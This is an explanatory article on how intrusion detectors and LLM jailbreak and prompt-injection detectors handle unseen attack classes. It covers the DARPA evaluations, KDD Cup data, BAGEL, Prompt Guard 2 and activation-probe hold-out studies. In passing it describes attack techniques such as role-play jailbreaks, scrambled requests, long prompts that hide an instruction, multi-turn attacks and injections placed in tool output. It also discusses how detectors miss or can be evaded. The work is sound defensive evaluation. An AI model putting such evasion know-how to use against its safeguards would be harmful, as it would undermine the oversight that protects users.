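# Specialist detector ensembles and general detectors against unseen classes of attack

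## The two designs and what counts as an unseen attack

An attack detector is a program that takes in network traffic, or text on its way to a language model, and raises an alarm when the input looks like an attack. On networks this is called intrusion detection, a field that dates from around 1980. Network attacks include floods of requests that take a server offline, scans that search a network for weak points, and exploits that give an attacker control of a machine. Detectors for language models are much newer. They look for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in data the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to take over its behaviour.

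A defender who has examples of several known attacks can build a separate detector for each attack and combine the outputs, or pool the examples and train a single classifier to tell attacks from ordinary use. The choice matters most when an attack arrives that nobody had examples of at training time. The first large public test showed how hard such attacks are to detect. In 1998 MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, simulated an air force base's network and launched more than 300 attacks against it. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues report in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that, at ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught between 63% and 93% of the attacks that had also appeared in the training data. The same systems missed roughly half of the new attacks that disabled a service or let an outsider in.

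### What each design takes in, learns and returns

A specialist detector recognises one known attack type or category. It learns a boundary around that attack from examples of it, often contrasted with benign inputs (harmless traffic or text that should pass) and sometimes with other attacks too. A specialist ensemble runs a set of these detectors on the same input and combines their scores into one decision.

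Giacinto, Perdisci and Roli built an unusually clear example of a specialist ensemble in *Network Intrusion Detection by Combining One-Class Classifiers*. Their system represents each network connection as 41 numbers, including its duration, its protocol, and the number of recent connections to the same machine. The researchers trained one detector for each of 21 attacks, using only examples of that attack, and used a taxonomy of attacks to sort the detectors into four categories. They dropped seven detectors that had so few training examples that they also gave high scores to normal traffic or other attacks. Each remaining detector scores every connection. If all the scores are below 0.5, the system labels the connection normal. Otherwise, it assigns the connection to the category of the detector with the highest score.

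The nearest counterpart for language models is BAGEL, a system described in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It uses nine copies of Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that Meta built to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. Each copy is tuned on a different dataset of attacks, which the paper treats as representing one type of attack, such as role-play jailbreaks or prompt injections. For each prompt, BAGEL picks a few copies at random to score it, shifts each score so that the copy's own cut-off becomes 0.5, and averages the results. For example, if a copy with a cut-off of 0.7 gives a prompt 0.8, it contributes 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.6. BAGEL classifies the prompt as malicious if the average is above 0.5.

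Prompt Guard 2 on its own is a general detector, a single classifier trained on all the known attacks together to separate attacks from benign inputs. Its training examples need only the labels "attack" and "benign". It learns whatever distinguishes the two and returns one score. BAGEL is not quite a pure specialist ensemble, because each of its specialists is a tuned copy of this general detector and may still respond to attacks outside its own dataset. Hassan and colleagues rely on this, and expect a copy tuned on jailbreaks to detect some of the words typical of other attacks.

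The two designs also differ in how much a person can learn from an alarm. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) distinguishes deciding whether a user is attempting a jailbreak from identifying which techniques the user has applied. A general detector does only the first, while a specialist ensemble can do both, which helps an analyst choose a response. For an unseen attack, though, no specialist has the right label, so the ensemble can at most identify the category. The rules of the 1998 evaluation allowed for this by having participants report the name of an old attack but only the category of a new one.

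### Detection rate, false alarm rate and threshold

Most detectors return a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, which someone has to choose. The detection rate is the share of attacks that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign inputs that trigger one.

Suppose a detector gives five attacks the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30. Of ten benign inputs, three score 0.75, 0.45 and 0.35, and the other seven score below 0.20. If the detector raises an alarm for scores above 0.80, its detection rate is 40% and its false alarm rate is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 raises the rates to 80% and 10%, and lowering it to 0.25 raises them to 100% and 30%. Only the threshold has changed, so a detection rate without its false alarm rate gives very little information about the detector.

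*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) includes a test of a published classifier from the company deepset. The classifier caught every attack in the test set but also flagged 332 of the 418 benign prompts, a false alarm rate of 79%. Its overall accuracy was 73%, only 7 percentage points higher than a program that flagged everything would have scored, because attacks made up 66% of the test set.

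Papers often call the detection rate recall or the true positive rate, and the false alarm rate the false positive rate. Hassan and colleagues report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that get through. On five datasets they kept out of training, BAGEL had an attack success rate of 34.2%, or a detection rate of 65.8%, at a false alarm rate of 30.7%. Intrusion detection papers often count false alarms per day instead, because security teams care about how many alerts they must check. The 1998 test network carried about 66,000 normal sessions a day, so a false alarm rate of 1% would have meant 660 false alarms daily. Lippmann and colleagues considered a system almost unusable once it produced hundreds of false alarms a day.

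### Misuse detection and anomaly detection

The division between specialist ensembles and general detectors is easy to confuse with an older one in intrusion detection, between misuse detection and anomaly detection. Misuse detection searches for activity that matches a description of an attack, while anomaly detection flags departures from a description of normal use. Giacinto and colleagues explain the difference in terms of signal processing, with attacks as the signal, which misuse detectors characterise, and normal activity as the noise, which anomaly detectors characterise. The idea of anomaly detection goes back at least to a 1980 report by Jim Anderson, who observed that intruders depart from a user's established habits.

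*Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) gives Snort as a working example of misuse detection and Zeek as one of anomaly detection. Snort compares network packets with a library of known malicious patterns, such as a web request that contains the path of a Linux server's password file. Zeek builds a profile of how people ordinarily use an application and flags deviations from it. Misuse detection usually gives few false alarms but misses new attacks, while anomaly detection can catch new attacks but also raises false alarms, for instance when an administrator connects a new server.

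Specialist ensembles and general detectors are both forms of misuse detection. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) defines a misuse detector as one that models both attacks and normal traffic as classes. Its answer can be either "attack", as with a general detector, or a type of attack, as with a specialist ensemble. Both designs learn from examples of attacks, and neither relies on a description of normal use that makes everything else suspicious. The survey found reviews that classed ordinary classifiers as anomaly detection despite their trouble with new classes of traffic. It also names two systems that reviews classified differently: one review called the first anomaly-based and the second hybrid, while another called both misuse-based.

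The same holds for prompt injection detectors. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) contrasts hand-written rules, which are fast and precise on known attack wording, with trained classifiers, which cope better with paraphrase but raise many false alarms when people ask legitimate questions about attacks. Both approaches work from a description of the attack.

A system with many detectors can still be an anomaly detector. Giacinto and Roli (2008), in *Intrusion detection in computer networks by a modular ensemble of one-class classifiers*, divided normal traffic by protocol and service and gave each group its own model and threshold. This is an ensemble of specialists in a sense, but each model specialises in a kind of normal use rather than a kind of attack. One-class detectors, which learn from examples of one class and reject what lies far from them, can be used for either anomaly or misuse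 detection. They do anomaly detection when the class is benign traffic and misuse detection when it is an attack, as in the 21-attack system.

The clearest example of how loosely a detector's method is tied to its category is *A Study in Using Neural Networks for Anomaly and Misuse Detection* (Ghosh and Schwartzbard, 1999), which used one design for both kinds of detection. Each program on a machine had its own neural network, which scored short strings of six system events. A counter added up the scores but steadily decayed, so a burst of suspicious strings could push it past the alarm threshold, while the effect of isolated ones faded. The networks were trained on normal sessions and random data for anomaly detection, and on attacks for misuse detection.

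The test set held 22 attack sessions and 139 benign ones. The anomaly version caught 17 of the 22 attacks (77.3%) with three false alarms (2.2%), and the misuse version caught 20 (90.9%) with 26 false alarms (18.7%). We can't tell from these figures which version is better at catching attacks, because their false-alarm rates differ and a single attack session changes the detection rate by 4.5 percentage points. The misuse version also had poor training data. There was at least a hundred times more normal data than attack data, and the labels marked whole sessions as attacks even where a single program had misbehaved, which trained the networks to treat some normal behaviour as malicious.

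### Four kinds of novelty

An unseen attack class is a kind of attack with no examples in the detector's training data. A "kind" can be defined narrowly or broadly, and the 1998 evaluation includes cases from most of that range.

The mildest kind of unseen attack is a new variant of a known one. The training data included an attack called warez, in which outsiders use a server to share files. Few people would call the test version a new attack, since it was similar except that the files were smaller, but most systems missed it.

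An unseen attack can also be a new type within a known category. The evaluation sorted attacks into four categories by the attacker's goal: probing a network, denying service, gaining local access from outside, and going from ordinary user to root, the account with full control of a machine. Two scanning tools, saint and mscan, appeared only in the test data, but they resembled the older scanners, and two systems caught almost 90% of all probes with very few false alarms. Almost every system missed two of the new denial-of-service attacks, although Lippmann and colleagues thought they should have been relatively easy to detect. One opened more than a hundred connections over a few minutes until the victim could start no more processes, and the other sent some 10,000 identical emails to one user within seconds. A new attack in a known category therefore won't necessarily look like the others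 in it, and how similar the attacks in a category are depends on the choice of taxonomy.

An attack can also be new when only its combination of known techniques is new. The evaluation's "at" attack, for example, was a normal buffer overflow, which writes more data into a program's memory than the program has set aside for it. The attacker installed it and used the Unix scheduling command "at" to run it later. The organisers wanted to learn whether a system could trace the delayed attack back to the connection that had planted it. Such combinations take almost no effort with language models, because anyone can put a role-play story and a scrambled request into the same prompt.

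The last kind of unseen attack falls outside every existing category. Hassan and colleagues sort malicious prompts into plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, then describe a newer threat in which an attacker spreads a harmful goal over several turns of conversation, each of which looks innocent. A scheme written for single prompts has no obvious place for such an attack. The four attacker goals used as categories in 1998 were so broad that almost any attack fit one of them. The organisers even classed a covert channel that looked like someone browsing the web once a day as access from outside. Whether an attack falls outside every category therefore depends partly on the attack and partly on how broadly the categories are drawn.

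### New vulnerabilities and familiar behaviour

The term "zero-day" is common in discussions of unseen attacks. It means an attack that exploits a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. In this definition the flaw is what is new, but a detector's input is packets, system events or text, not the flaw itself.

*Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) classified 42 incidents from a four-year period by the source of their novelty. It found that the flaws were new but most of the attacks then followed familiar patterns. Its main example is Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in 2021 in a widely used logging component. An attacker could send text that caused the component to look something up on a remote server, and the lookup could load and run the attacker's code. Running code on someone else's machine is among the oldest goals of attackers,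 so only the route was new. The flaw had been present for more than eight years with no report of a machine-learning detector finding it, but once it was public, several vendors quickly detected variations on the attack.

The paper then adds two public databases of zero-day flaws, bringing the total to 937 distinct records. About 71% involve memory corruption, the family that includes buffer overflows and several of the 1998 attacks. This larger set is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The databases list only exploited software flaws, so they could not contain an attack that was new in some other way, and they classify each flaw without recording what the traffic looked like. The claim about behaviour therefore depends mostly on the 42 incidents and on individual cases. These are enough to show that a new vulnerability need not produce new behaviour, but not to estimate reliably how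 often this happens.

The 1998 results are consistent with this. The new attacks for gaining root exploited different weaknesses from those in the training data but left similar traces, mainly because the attacker ended up typing commands with root privileges. The two best systems caught roughly 60% to 70% of all attacks in that category, old and new, with fewer than four false alarms a day.

Jibunoh and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion, that anomaly detectors are by definition not trained to detect zero-day attacks. This seems too strong, because a detector can catch the familiar later stages of an attack without any information about the flaw that let the attacker in. Their other warning, that some zero-day attacks look statistically normal from start to finish, is harder to answer. Their examples include Heartbleed, a bug that leaked the memory of web servers, and the processor flaws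 Spectre and Meltdown. If an attack leaves nothing unusual in a detector's input data, then specialist ensembles, general detectors and anomaly detectors all have nothing to detect. Anyone who claims to detect "zero-days" therefore needs to say whether the behaviour was unseen or only the flaw.

### An example with three features

A few invented data points help show how the designs differ. Suppose a detector scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on three features: how many odd characters it contains, how much role-play wording it uses, and how long it is.

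| Input | Odd characters | Role-play wording | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign centre | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Known attack A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Known attack B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unseen attack U1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Unseen attack U2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Harmless long contract H | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.85 |

The benign centre stands for a typical prompt. Attack A scrambles a forbidden request into symbols, and attack B asks the model to play a character who has no rules. The training data contain examples of both. U1 combines the two techniques, each in a slightly weaker form. U2 is a very long, plainly worded prompt with the harmful instruction hidden in the middle, and it fits neither category. H is a contract that a user has pasted in for a summary. Of the three features, only length differs between H and U2, by 0.05.

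## How detection of unseen attacks is measured

To measure how well a detector handles unseen attacks, testers have to leave some attacks out of its training data and save them for the test. There are several ways to do this, and a detector can look excellent under one and poor under another. Much of the early evidence comes from the 1998 DARPA evaluation, whose organisers deliberately included new attacks.

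### The 1998 DARPA evaluation

Lippmann and colleagues gave six research groups seven weeks of simulated traffic, with every attack labelled, to use in writing rules or training classifiers. At the end of October 1998 the groups received two more weeks of traffic, unlabelled, and returned lists of suspected attacks with a score for each. The organisers then calculated how many attacks each system caught at different numbers of false alarms per day.

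The test weeks contained 120 attacks. Some belonged to types from the training data and the rest to 15 new types. The organisers had invented four of the new types for the test, and the other 11 were existing types that they had left out of the training data.

| Category | Attacks in the test | Best detection rate | False alarms a day | New attacks, at ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
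| Probing a network | 17 | almost 97% | about 8 | no significant difference from old |
| From user to root | 38 | 60–70% | below 4 | no significant difference from old |
| Denying service | 43 | 65% | very few | below 25% caught |
| Access from outside | 22 | below 35% | not given | below 25% caught |

In the last two categories, the best systems missed more than three quarters of the new attacks, although the paper's abstract gives the share as roughly half. The first figure seems to be a share of individual attacks, while the abstract's may be a share of attack types. The three best systems completely missed nine of the 15 new types, which is closer to half.

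The systems had the most trouble detecting the new attacks that least resembled the old ones. They missed almost all of the new methods of gaining access from outside, which used different network services and mechanisms from those in the training data.

The percentages for old and new attacks average the two best systems in each category. The organisers could pick those systems only after seeing the results, so a defender who had to choose beforehand would probably have done worse. The samples were also small. Lippmann and colleagues put two standard deviations at 12 to 18 percentage points, so a gap of ten points between two systems could easily be due to chance.

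Detection also depended on the type of data a system monitored. On the one machine that kept detailed logs of program activity, two sets of handwritten rules caught 77% and 91% of the 22 attempts to gain root, with less than one false alarm a day. An anomaly detector that had learned normal program behaviour caught all 22, but with slightly more than ten false alarms a day.

The organisers designed a second evaluation mainly to test detection of new attacks. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports that the best system in each category caught on average 72% of old attacks and 19% of new ones, with no more than ten false alarms a day. All 18 systems missed ten of the 58 attack types entirely. Often this was because the systems did not examine the network protocol that the attack used, or did not examine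 it in enough detail. Choosing between specialist and general detectors would not fix this, since both would lack the evidence.

### Flaws in the simulated traffic

The organisers simulated all the traffic because real traffic would have exposed people's emails and passwords. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that nobody had shown that the simulated traffic would cause as many false alarms as real traffic. Real networks carry many malformed and odd-looking packets unrelated to attacks, and McHugh found no sign that the organisers had included any. The simulated base also carried very little traffic, between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the four days McHugh checked, while an engineering school with about 1,000 computers carried around 10 megabits per second. McHugh estimated that the same systems might raise ten to a hundred times as many false alarms per day on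 a network that busy.

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed how much a detector could gain from artifacts in the simulated traffic. They built a detector that they thought could not work. It checks one byte of the packet that opens a connection and raises an alarm if that byte's value never occurred in training. The best version, which used the third byte of the sender's address, detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms over the whole test. That would have put it among the top systems of 1999. When they mixed in an equal duration of real traffic from a university server, the same version detected none of the attacks.

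Treating unfamiliar addresses as a sign of attack worked because the simulated training traffic contained only 29 outside addresses that opened connections, so an unfamiliar address usually belonged to an attacker. But a public web server regularly gets connections from new addresses. The university server had connections from 24,924 addresses, and more than half of them first appeared in the second half of the data.

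The false alarm figures from both evaluations are therefore poor guides to false alarms on a real network. The finding that systems missed new attacks is more reliable. Lippmann and colleagues argue that it depends mainly on the traces each attack left and on how the systems worked, not on the background traffic. The quirks that Mahoney and Chan found also made attacks easier to catch, so they cannot explain why the systems missed so many.

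### The KDD Cup 1999 data

Many researchers know the 1998 traffic only through the KDD Cup 1999 dataset, which was made from it for a machine-learning contest. The training set has about 4.9 million connections, each described by 41 numbers, the same format that the 21-attack ensemble of Giacinto, Perdisci and Roli takes as input. The training set covers 24 attack types and the test set adds 14 more, so the dataset can be used to test detectors on unseen attacks.

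Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues found in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* that many papers took both their training and test examples from the training part of the data, so their tests included none of the 14 attack types that appear only in the test part. These papers reported that even very simple methods classified about 98% of connections correctly.

Many records are also duplicates, about 78% in the training data and 75% in the test data. Removing them reduces the attack records in the training data from 3.9 million to 262,178. If the data are split at random into training and test sets, many test records will therefore have an exact copy in the training set, and a program that memorised its training examples would do well.

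Tavallaee and colleagues tested how easy the data were to classify by training seven common methods three times each on random samples of 50,000 records. All 21 classifiers correctly labelled 98% of the training records and 87% of the test records. Because most records are so easy, the dataset is of little use for distinguishing good methods from mediocre ones. The researchers released a smaller version, NSL-KDD, which removes the duplicate records and has a larger share of difficult ones. NSL-KDD separates methods better, but its percentages depend on how many difficult records the researchers included, so they are not comparable with percentages from the original dataset.

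The KDD data avoid one of the earlier problems because, as Tavallaee and colleagues note, the 41 numbers leave out the addresses and packet details that revealed attackers in the simulation. But the data still describe simulated traffic, so McHugh's doubts about its realism apply to them too. Engen, Vincent and Phalp, in *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set*, also point to conflicting published results on the data.

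### Five ways to divide the data

In a random split, the tester shuffles all the examples and sets some aside for testing. In cross-validation, a more thorough version, the tester divides the data into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Each attack type normally appears in both the training and test data, so a random split shows whether a detector has learned the known attacks but provides no evidence about unseen attack classes. A detector that fails this test is unlikely to be useful anywhere.

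In **class hold-out**, the tester removes every example of one attack class, trains on the remaining attacks and the benign inputs, and sets the threshold before testing on the missing class. The tester then restores that class and repeats the process with the next. In the three-feature example, the tester would train on symbol-scrambling (attack A) and test on role-play (attack B), then do the reverse. The results would show how well a detector trained on one technique detects the other. They would not show how well it detects U2, the very long prompt, because neither A nor B is unusually long.

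Class hold-out is the most direct test of an unseen class, but its difficulty depends on how broadly the tester defines a class. If the tester removes only one kind of flood from the training data, the detector can still learn from similar floods. Removing all denial-of-service attacks makes the test much harder. The held-out class is also no longer really unseen if the tester uses it to choose the threshold, the input features or the best of several models. For detectors built on a language model, the model's training text may also have included descriptions of the attack.

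In dataset hold-out, the tester removes from the training data everything that came from one source, whatever kinds of attack it contains. A new source brings new authors, topics and formatting, so the test shows whether the detector learned features of attacks or only features of its training sources. The attack class may not be new, however, because another dataset may contain the same technique. In class hold-out, by contrast, the detector has already been trained on the style of the missing class if that class comes from the same sources as the training data.

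In a split by date, the tester trains the detector on everything collected before a chosen date and tests it on what came later. This is closest to what a defender faces, because attacks and ordinary use both change over time. However, a fall in the detection rate is hard to explain, since it could come from new attacks, new variants of old ones or a change in what users write. If nothing very new appeared in the later period, the result mostly measures detection of known attacks, so the tester should report results separately for attacks that first appeared after the date. The test weeks of 1998 came after the training weeks, but the organisers scripted both, so the differences between them reflect the organisers' choices rather than natural change over time.

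In a test with an **undisclosed attack set**, people who did not build the detector prepare attacks and keep them secret until the test. The 1998 evaluation included four types of attack invented for it, and the three best systems missed all four. Secrecy prevents developers from tuning a detector to the attacks, even by accident. But the attacks cover only what their writers thought of, and they become ordinary training data once published. Keeping the attacks secret is also not always enough to prevent tuning to the test. McHugh noticed that almost all the 1998 attacks that went beyond scanning were aimed at a handful of machines, which the labels in the training data would have revealed. A participant could have cut false alarms by ignoring every other machine, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

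Testers can combine these designs by removing a class of attack from every training dataset, then testing on examples of that class from a source that is also missing from training. This comes closer to simulating a new attack from a new attacker, but a fall in the detection rate could then be due to the new class or the new source.

### Holding out a dataset of prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of random splits and dataset hold-out for language models. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password, and the benign ones include office emails and everyday questions.

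The detectors are activation probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. Activations are lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes a prompt. Fomin's main probe uses the activations from the last layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Like Prompt Guard 2, it is a general detector.

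Fomin summarises the results with AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. An AUC of 1 means every attack scores above every benign input, and guessing would give 0.5. In the earlier example, pairing each of the five attacks with each of the ten benign inputs gives 50 pairs. The attack scores higher in 45 of them, so the AUC is 0.90.

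Under five-fold cross-validation, the main probe had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin removed each dataset from training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. It also fell for three other models.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
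| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The last gap is slightly wrong, since the two scores beside it differ by 16.9 points. More importantly, each hold-out AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained probes (Fomin merged two of the datasets). The best threshold varied from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so a score of 0.4 could mean different things from different probes. Some of the fall in AUC may come from this mismatch rather than from a failure to tell attacks from benign prompts within a dataset.

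The results for individual datasets still suggest that the problem is real. Six datasets came with their own test portions, so Fomin could compare a probe's accuracy on each one with and without training examples from that dataset. Without them, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset and from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples, so small differences mean little. Results also varied by model. One set of injections was hidden in the output of software tools. When the dataset containing them was held out of training, the Llama probe detected 98.9% of these injections and the smallest Qwen probe detected none.

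#### Shortcut features

A random split inflates a detector's score so much because six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign text, so a probe can label their text correctly just by recognising the dataset. For example, it could learn to label anything resembling the emails of Enron, a former energy company, as harmless. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time, which shows that the datasets are easy to recognise.

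Fomin looked for such shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable idea. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight. Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset in turn and recorded, for each feature, the smallest fraction of its original weight that remained. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was removed, so it owed nearly all its influence to that dataset.

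Fomin called a feature a shortcut if it kept less than half its weight. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) were for Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and raising it from 30% to 70% increases the Llama figure from 14% to 56%.

Removing all 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe changed its average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much of the same information. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The study shows convincingly that random splits overstate performance on new sources, but its evidence for why this happens is less clear.

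#### Holding out a whole category

In an appendix, Fomin also removed whole categories, which comes closer to testing an unseen attack class. Overall, this lowered accuracy by a further 2.6 points and AUC by a further 2.8.

| Category removed | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections in outside data | 62.3% | 61.6% |
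| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The harmful requests come from two datasets with similar contents. When Fomin removed only one, the probe could learn from the other, but without both it missed more than half of the harmful requests. The jailbreak figure hardly changed, possibly because the probe still trained on other jailbreaks. Fomin's jailbreak category consists of two datasets, but at least two of the datasets listed as mixed also contain jailbreaks, and these seem to have stayed in training. If so, the probe was never tested on jailbreaks as an unseen class. The appendix also doesn't report a false alarm rate for each attack category, so some of the differences could come from a change in how readily the probe raises an alarm.

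### Why false alarm rates must match

Fomin's comparison of the Llama probe with Prompt Guard 2 shows how misleading results at a lower threshold can be. The table gives detection rates, with the false alarm rate at the top of each column.

| Attack | Prompt Guard 2 (0.4%) | Probe, threshold 0.5 (6.8%) | Probe, stricter threshold (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 69.7% | 45.8% |
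| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 71.2% | 20.4% |
| Injections in outside data | 37.3% | 66.7% | 20.5% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 79.2% | 11.5% |

In the first two columns, the probe does better than Prompt Guard 2 on three of the four kinds of attack, but it raises 17 times as many false alarms. When both detectors have the same false alarm rate, Prompt Guard 2 does better on three of the four. According to the paper's introduction, the probe leads Prompt Guard 2 on injections in outside data at equal false alarm rates, but these figures from its appendix show the reverse. The comparison at equal rates is still not entirely fair, because Fomin kept each test dataset out of the probe's training but had no control over what data Meta used to train Prompt Guard 2.

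The ranking can change again at another false alarm rate. At 3%, the probe catches 55.6% of jailbreaks and Llama Guard, a larger Meta classifier, catches 28.9%, but on harmful requests Llama Guard catches 97.4% and the probe 63.9%. AUC does not show which detector is better at a particular false alarm rate, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no defender would use. The probe has a respectable AUC of 0.912, but it misses four in five jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.4%.

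Testers also need to run both detectors on the same benign inputs. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probe flagged 0.4% of held-out everyday questions and 17.4% of held-out Enron emails. A tester who measured false alarms on the questions alone would choose a threshold that flagged too many benign emails.

Another problem with counting false alarms per day, as the DARPA evaluations did, is that the count depends on how busy the network is. A 1% false alarm rate would have meant 660 false alarms a day in 1998, but would mean 66,000 on a network a hundred times busier. The percentage is safer for comparing detectors, as long as both papers count the same thing, whether packets, sessions or prompts.

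### Pooled results and the weakest class

A single detection rate for all attacks gives most weight to whichever attacks are most common in the test. In the KDD test data, about 81% of records are attacks. Two kinds of flood make up over 71% of all records, or roughly 88% of the attacks, so a detector that recognised only those two would still have a detection rate of about 88%.

Fomin's benchmark has a milder form of the problem. HarmBench, one of its two sets of harmful requests, supplies only 400 of the 105,000 prompts. A probe that went from catching every HarmBench prompt to catching none would lose only 0.4 percentage points of overall accuracy. In the 1998 evaluation, the best system caught about 75% of all attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day, but a reader couldn't tell from that figure that the system completely missed nine of the new types. The obvious remedy is to report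 every class separately, with its number of examples.

Some papers average the detection rates for the separate classes, so that a common class counts no more than a rare one. The average still describes attackers who choose classes without regard to what works. If each class makes up a share *p* of all attacks, and the detector catches a share *d* of that class, the overall detection rate is the sum of *p* × *d* over the classes. The tester sets the values of *p* by choosing the test data, but in real use the attackers set them. Attackers who can find out which class gets through most often will move towards it, and the overall detection rate will fall towards the lowest *d*.

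At a threshold of 0.5, which gave false alarms on about 7% of benign prompts, the Llama probe's detection rate averaged 73% across the six held-out datasets that contain only attacks. The lowest rate was 43%, on HarmBench. An attacker cannot always switch to the class that is detected least, because different attacks serve different goals. A harmful request doesn't help someone steal a password, for example. The fairest worst case therefore compares attacks that could achieve the same goal. The gap can be just as large among those attacks, since the same probe caught 91% of AdvBench, the other set of harmful requests, compared with 43% of HarmBench.

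The lowest rate also has weaknesses as a measure. A class with few examples may have a low rate by chance, and the more small classes a tester includes, the more likely this is to happen to at least one of them. In 1998 there were only 17 probes, so each one changed the detection rate for probes by about 6 percentage points. The lowest rate covers only the classes that someone thought to test, and an opponent may find one that the detector catches less often. An opponent can also try repeatedly. If a detector catches 90% of attacks and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one gets through, unless the defender acts on the earlier alarms.

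Fomin states that dataset hold-out does not measure how well a detector performs against an attacker who adapts to it, and cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences. A hold-out test can still help a defender choose between detectors if the defender looks at the results for each class as well as the average. Suppose that, at the same false alarm rate, one detector catches 95%, 95% and 20% of three held-out classes, and another catches 65% of each. The first has the better average, 70% against 65%, but an attacker who found its weak class would get through 80% of the time.

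## One detector for each known attack: what the ensemble does with a new one

The narrowest kind of specialist detector is a signature, a rule that describes one recognisable piece of an attack. Snort has a library of such rules, so it is in effect an ensemble of very small specialists. Security researchers have often claimed that such a system cannot detect attacks newer than its rules. Holm (2014) tested this claim in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*.

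### Signatures

Holm ran 356 severe attacks against Snort with an official rule set dated 14 November 2006, as Boeder and Januchowski note in *Zero-day DDoS Attack Detection* (2022). The rules were older than 183 of the attacks, and Snort detected an average of 17% of these, or about 31. After examining how the matching rules worked, how prone they were to false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them, Holm conservatively estimated the detection rate at 8.2%, or about 15 attacks.

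Attackers reuse parts, so a rule can match an attack that its author never saw. A rule that matches the path of a password file will detect any exploit that requests the file, whichever flaw the exploit uses. Many exploits also contain a long run of "do nothing" instructions, so that a jump to roughly the right place in memory still reaches the attacker's code. A rule that detects these runs doesn't depend on the flaw either. But an attacker who knows about a rule can often rewrite the part it matches, which is one reason to prefer the lower estimate.

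Snort detected only 54% of the other 173 attacks, which its rules should in theory have covered. Novelty therefore lowered detection from 54% to 17% in this test. Holm's conservative estimate makes some allowance for false alarms, but it is not a detection rate at a measured false alarm rate, so it can't be ranked against the results below.

### Fourteen one-class detectors

A detector that learns from examples of an attack can also catch similar attacks. Giacinto and colleagues hoped that the detectors in their 21-attack ensemble would together form "generalized attack signatures" that would catch new attacks with few false alarms.

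They trained each detector with a simple method, k-means with a single cluster. It averages the training examples of one attack to find their centre, and the detector then accepts a new connection if it lies close enough to that centre. They set each detector to reject 5% of its own training examples so that a few odd records don't stretch the region it accepts.

After the researchers dropped the seven undertrained detectors, 14 remained. Four covered probes, five covered denial of service, four covered access from outside, and one covered going from user to root, a category the ensemble had learned from a single attack, perl. The researchers thought the remaining detectors might still catch the seven attacks without a detector by generalising to them.

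The largest output decides the label, so one detector is enough to raise an alarm. The ensemble therefore flags anything that falls in any of the 14 regions, and one badly fitted detector can cause a large number of false alarms. The researchers averaged each detector's output over the training data and found that some detectors for access from outside scored normal traffic above 0.5, the alarm threshold. They added a second threshold of 0.515 to deal with this.

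They also tried a stricter rule for labelling a connection as access from outside. The highest score still had to come from a detector in that category and exceed 0.515, but at least seven of the 14 detectors also had to score above 0.5. Only four specialise in that category, so at least three detectors for other kinds of attack had to score above 0.5 too. The rule therefore gives up some of the specialisation by requiring a connection to look like many attacks at once.

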